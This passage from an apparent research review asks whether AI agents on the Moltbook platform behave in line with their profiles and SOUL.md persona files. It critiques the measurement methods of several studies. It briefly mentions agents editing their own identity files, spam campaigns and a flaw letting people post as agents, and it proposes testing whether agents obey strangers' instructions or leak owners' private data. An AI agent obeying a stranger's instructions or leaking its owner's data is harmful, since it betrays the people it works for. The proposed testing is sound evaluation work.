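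Li and colleagues ran the test closest to a behavioural forecast. They used nine weeks of activity to predict which new communities each agent would join in the tenth, with ten guesses per agent. Guessing the most popular communities was right at least once for 4.4% of agents, while guessing communities whose content matched the agent's profile was right at least once for only 0.4%. Adding the profile to one of the strongest methods did not meaningfully improve its success rate, which stayed at about 4.5%.

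Matching communities to the agent's own earlier posts also did poorly, at 1.1%, so the poor result for profiles doesn't show that they were inaccurate. The test also excluded communities an agent had already joined, so an agent that found its favourite topic early and stayed there could not count as a success.

### Measures that can hide a match

An overlap of 2.3% is weak evidence that profiles and posts are unrelated, because the measure can hardly go much higher when profiles are this short. If a profile has six different words and the agent's posts have 250, the overlap is only 6/250, or 2.4%, even when all six words appear in the posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that comparing meanings could find similarities that their word comparison misses.

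The 97.9% figure measures where agents post, not what they write about. One general community held 63% of all posts, and it was the only community that appeared in the examples in Moltbook's instructions. An agent whose profile is about chess counts as a mismatch if it writes about chess in the general community. Most communities also covered nearly every topic, whatever their names.

The *MoltNet* comparison avoids these problems, but its threshold is strict. If similarities follow a bell curve with the same spread for real and random pairs, a rate of 11.0% means comments are on average about 0.4 standard deviations closer to their author's profile than to a random one. For posts, the difference is less than 0.1.

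Automatic commands may have lowered the published figure of 5.8% for posts. In the *MoltNet* data, 57% of all posts were commands for a token-trading system, written in a fixed format that has little to do with any profile. If the share was the same among agents with profiles, and no command exceeded the threshold, then nearly 14% of their other posts exceeded it. That would still be a weak relation, but a stronger one than the published figure suggests.

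### The profile may be the wrong text

SOUL.md goes into the model's input, while the profile is a by-product that may leave out most of what SOUL.md contains. The profile can also become outdated. An agent with permission to edit its SOUL.md may change its identity after registering, or the software may stop sending the persona to the model, as happened with Paul. Many owners may also keep the default SOUL.md, which contains general advice such as "Have opinions", so their agents could have different profiles but the same role description.

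In Roytburg and Ippolito's simulated network, by contrast, the prompt included the Moltbook profile and some earlier posts. Most of their methods usually identified the persona from an agent's pooled posts. This suggests that such text can influence agents when it is in the prompt, although the earlier posts may have had more influence than the profile.

Luo and colleagues found indirect evidence that profiles leave out some of what shapes an agent. They compared 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter posts on 43 features, such as topics, mood and sentence length. Agents resembled their own owners more than expected by chance on 37 of these features. The correlations were small, with a median of 0.07 across all 43 features and a maximum of 0.17. The median was about the same among the roughly 5,300 agents without a profile.

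The researchers think agents resemble their owners mainly because of everyday contact between them. Their evidence is that pairs that were alike in one respect tended to be alike in others. But an owner who wrote a long SOUL.md in a personal style could produce the same pattern, and the researchers couldn't read those files. Either way, the correlations are too small to predict much about a single agent.

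### Schedules, scripts and people

The checklist also determines much of what agents do. From early February, OpenClaw agents on Moltbook fetched it from the platform every 30 minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to compare behaviour before and after each change to the checklist. Around 1 March, a new version included an instruction not to post just because time had passed, and posts per day fell by 48%. Advice to upvote good content had little visible effect while it was only in a reference document. When it became a step in the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. Other things changed during these weeks, so the comparisons are rough.

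If the checklist largely determines when and where an agent posts, the persona can mainly affect what the agent writes and how. This would explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Wilson and colleagues gave all their agents the same checklist and mostly measured writing style, while the platform-wide studies examined topics and communities.

Some accounts had no working persona. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) identified two spam campaigns that posted through agent accounts, at a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute. A security flaw also let people post as any agent.

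The number of agents under human influence is uncertain. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, estimated it from the timing of posts, assuming that an agent following a schedule posts at regular intervals. For each of 9,838 accounts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their average. Li classified the 15.3% of accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced.

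But an agent that wakes on a regular schedule can still post irregularly, because it doesn't post every time. If it posts independently with probability *p* each time it wakes, the ratio is √(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.2 this is 0.89, so Li's method would not classify the agent as autonomous, and a few days with the computer switched off could push the ratio above 1. Scripts can also be irregular. Of the 100 most active long-lasting accounts that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, 99 had irregular timing, and many acted less than a minute apart, which suggests they were run by software.

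Li also found that irregular accounts returned first after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. This fits the idea that people were paying attention to those accounts, but it doesn't show that they wrote the posts.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The easiest step would be to repeat the *MoltNet* comparison without the token commands and with separate random baselines for posts and comments. If similarity to the profile rose substantially, part of the apparent mismatch would be due to how it was measured.

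To test whether SOUL.md files predict agents' new posts better than their profiles do, researchers would need owners' permission to read the files. They would also need a log showing what the model received before each post and whether a schedule, a script or a person triggered it. If SOUL.md predicts better, the platform-wide studies were using the wrong text. If neither predicts much, even for scheduled posts that nobody steered, the persona probably has little influence in ordinary use. If the profile predicts well once scripted and human-steered posts are removed, including those posts had masked the relation between profiles and posts.

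Researchers can't tell from logs alone whether the file causes the behaviour, since an owner who writes a combative SOUL.md may also give the agent combative tasks. A stronger version of the 13-agent experiment would assign several agents to each file at random, use a timer message that doesn't mention SOUL.md, and swap the files halfway through the run. The files should list traits such as "cautious" but give no instructions about length or disagreement. The researchers should also record decisions, such as whether the agent follows a stranger's instructions or shares its owner's private information.
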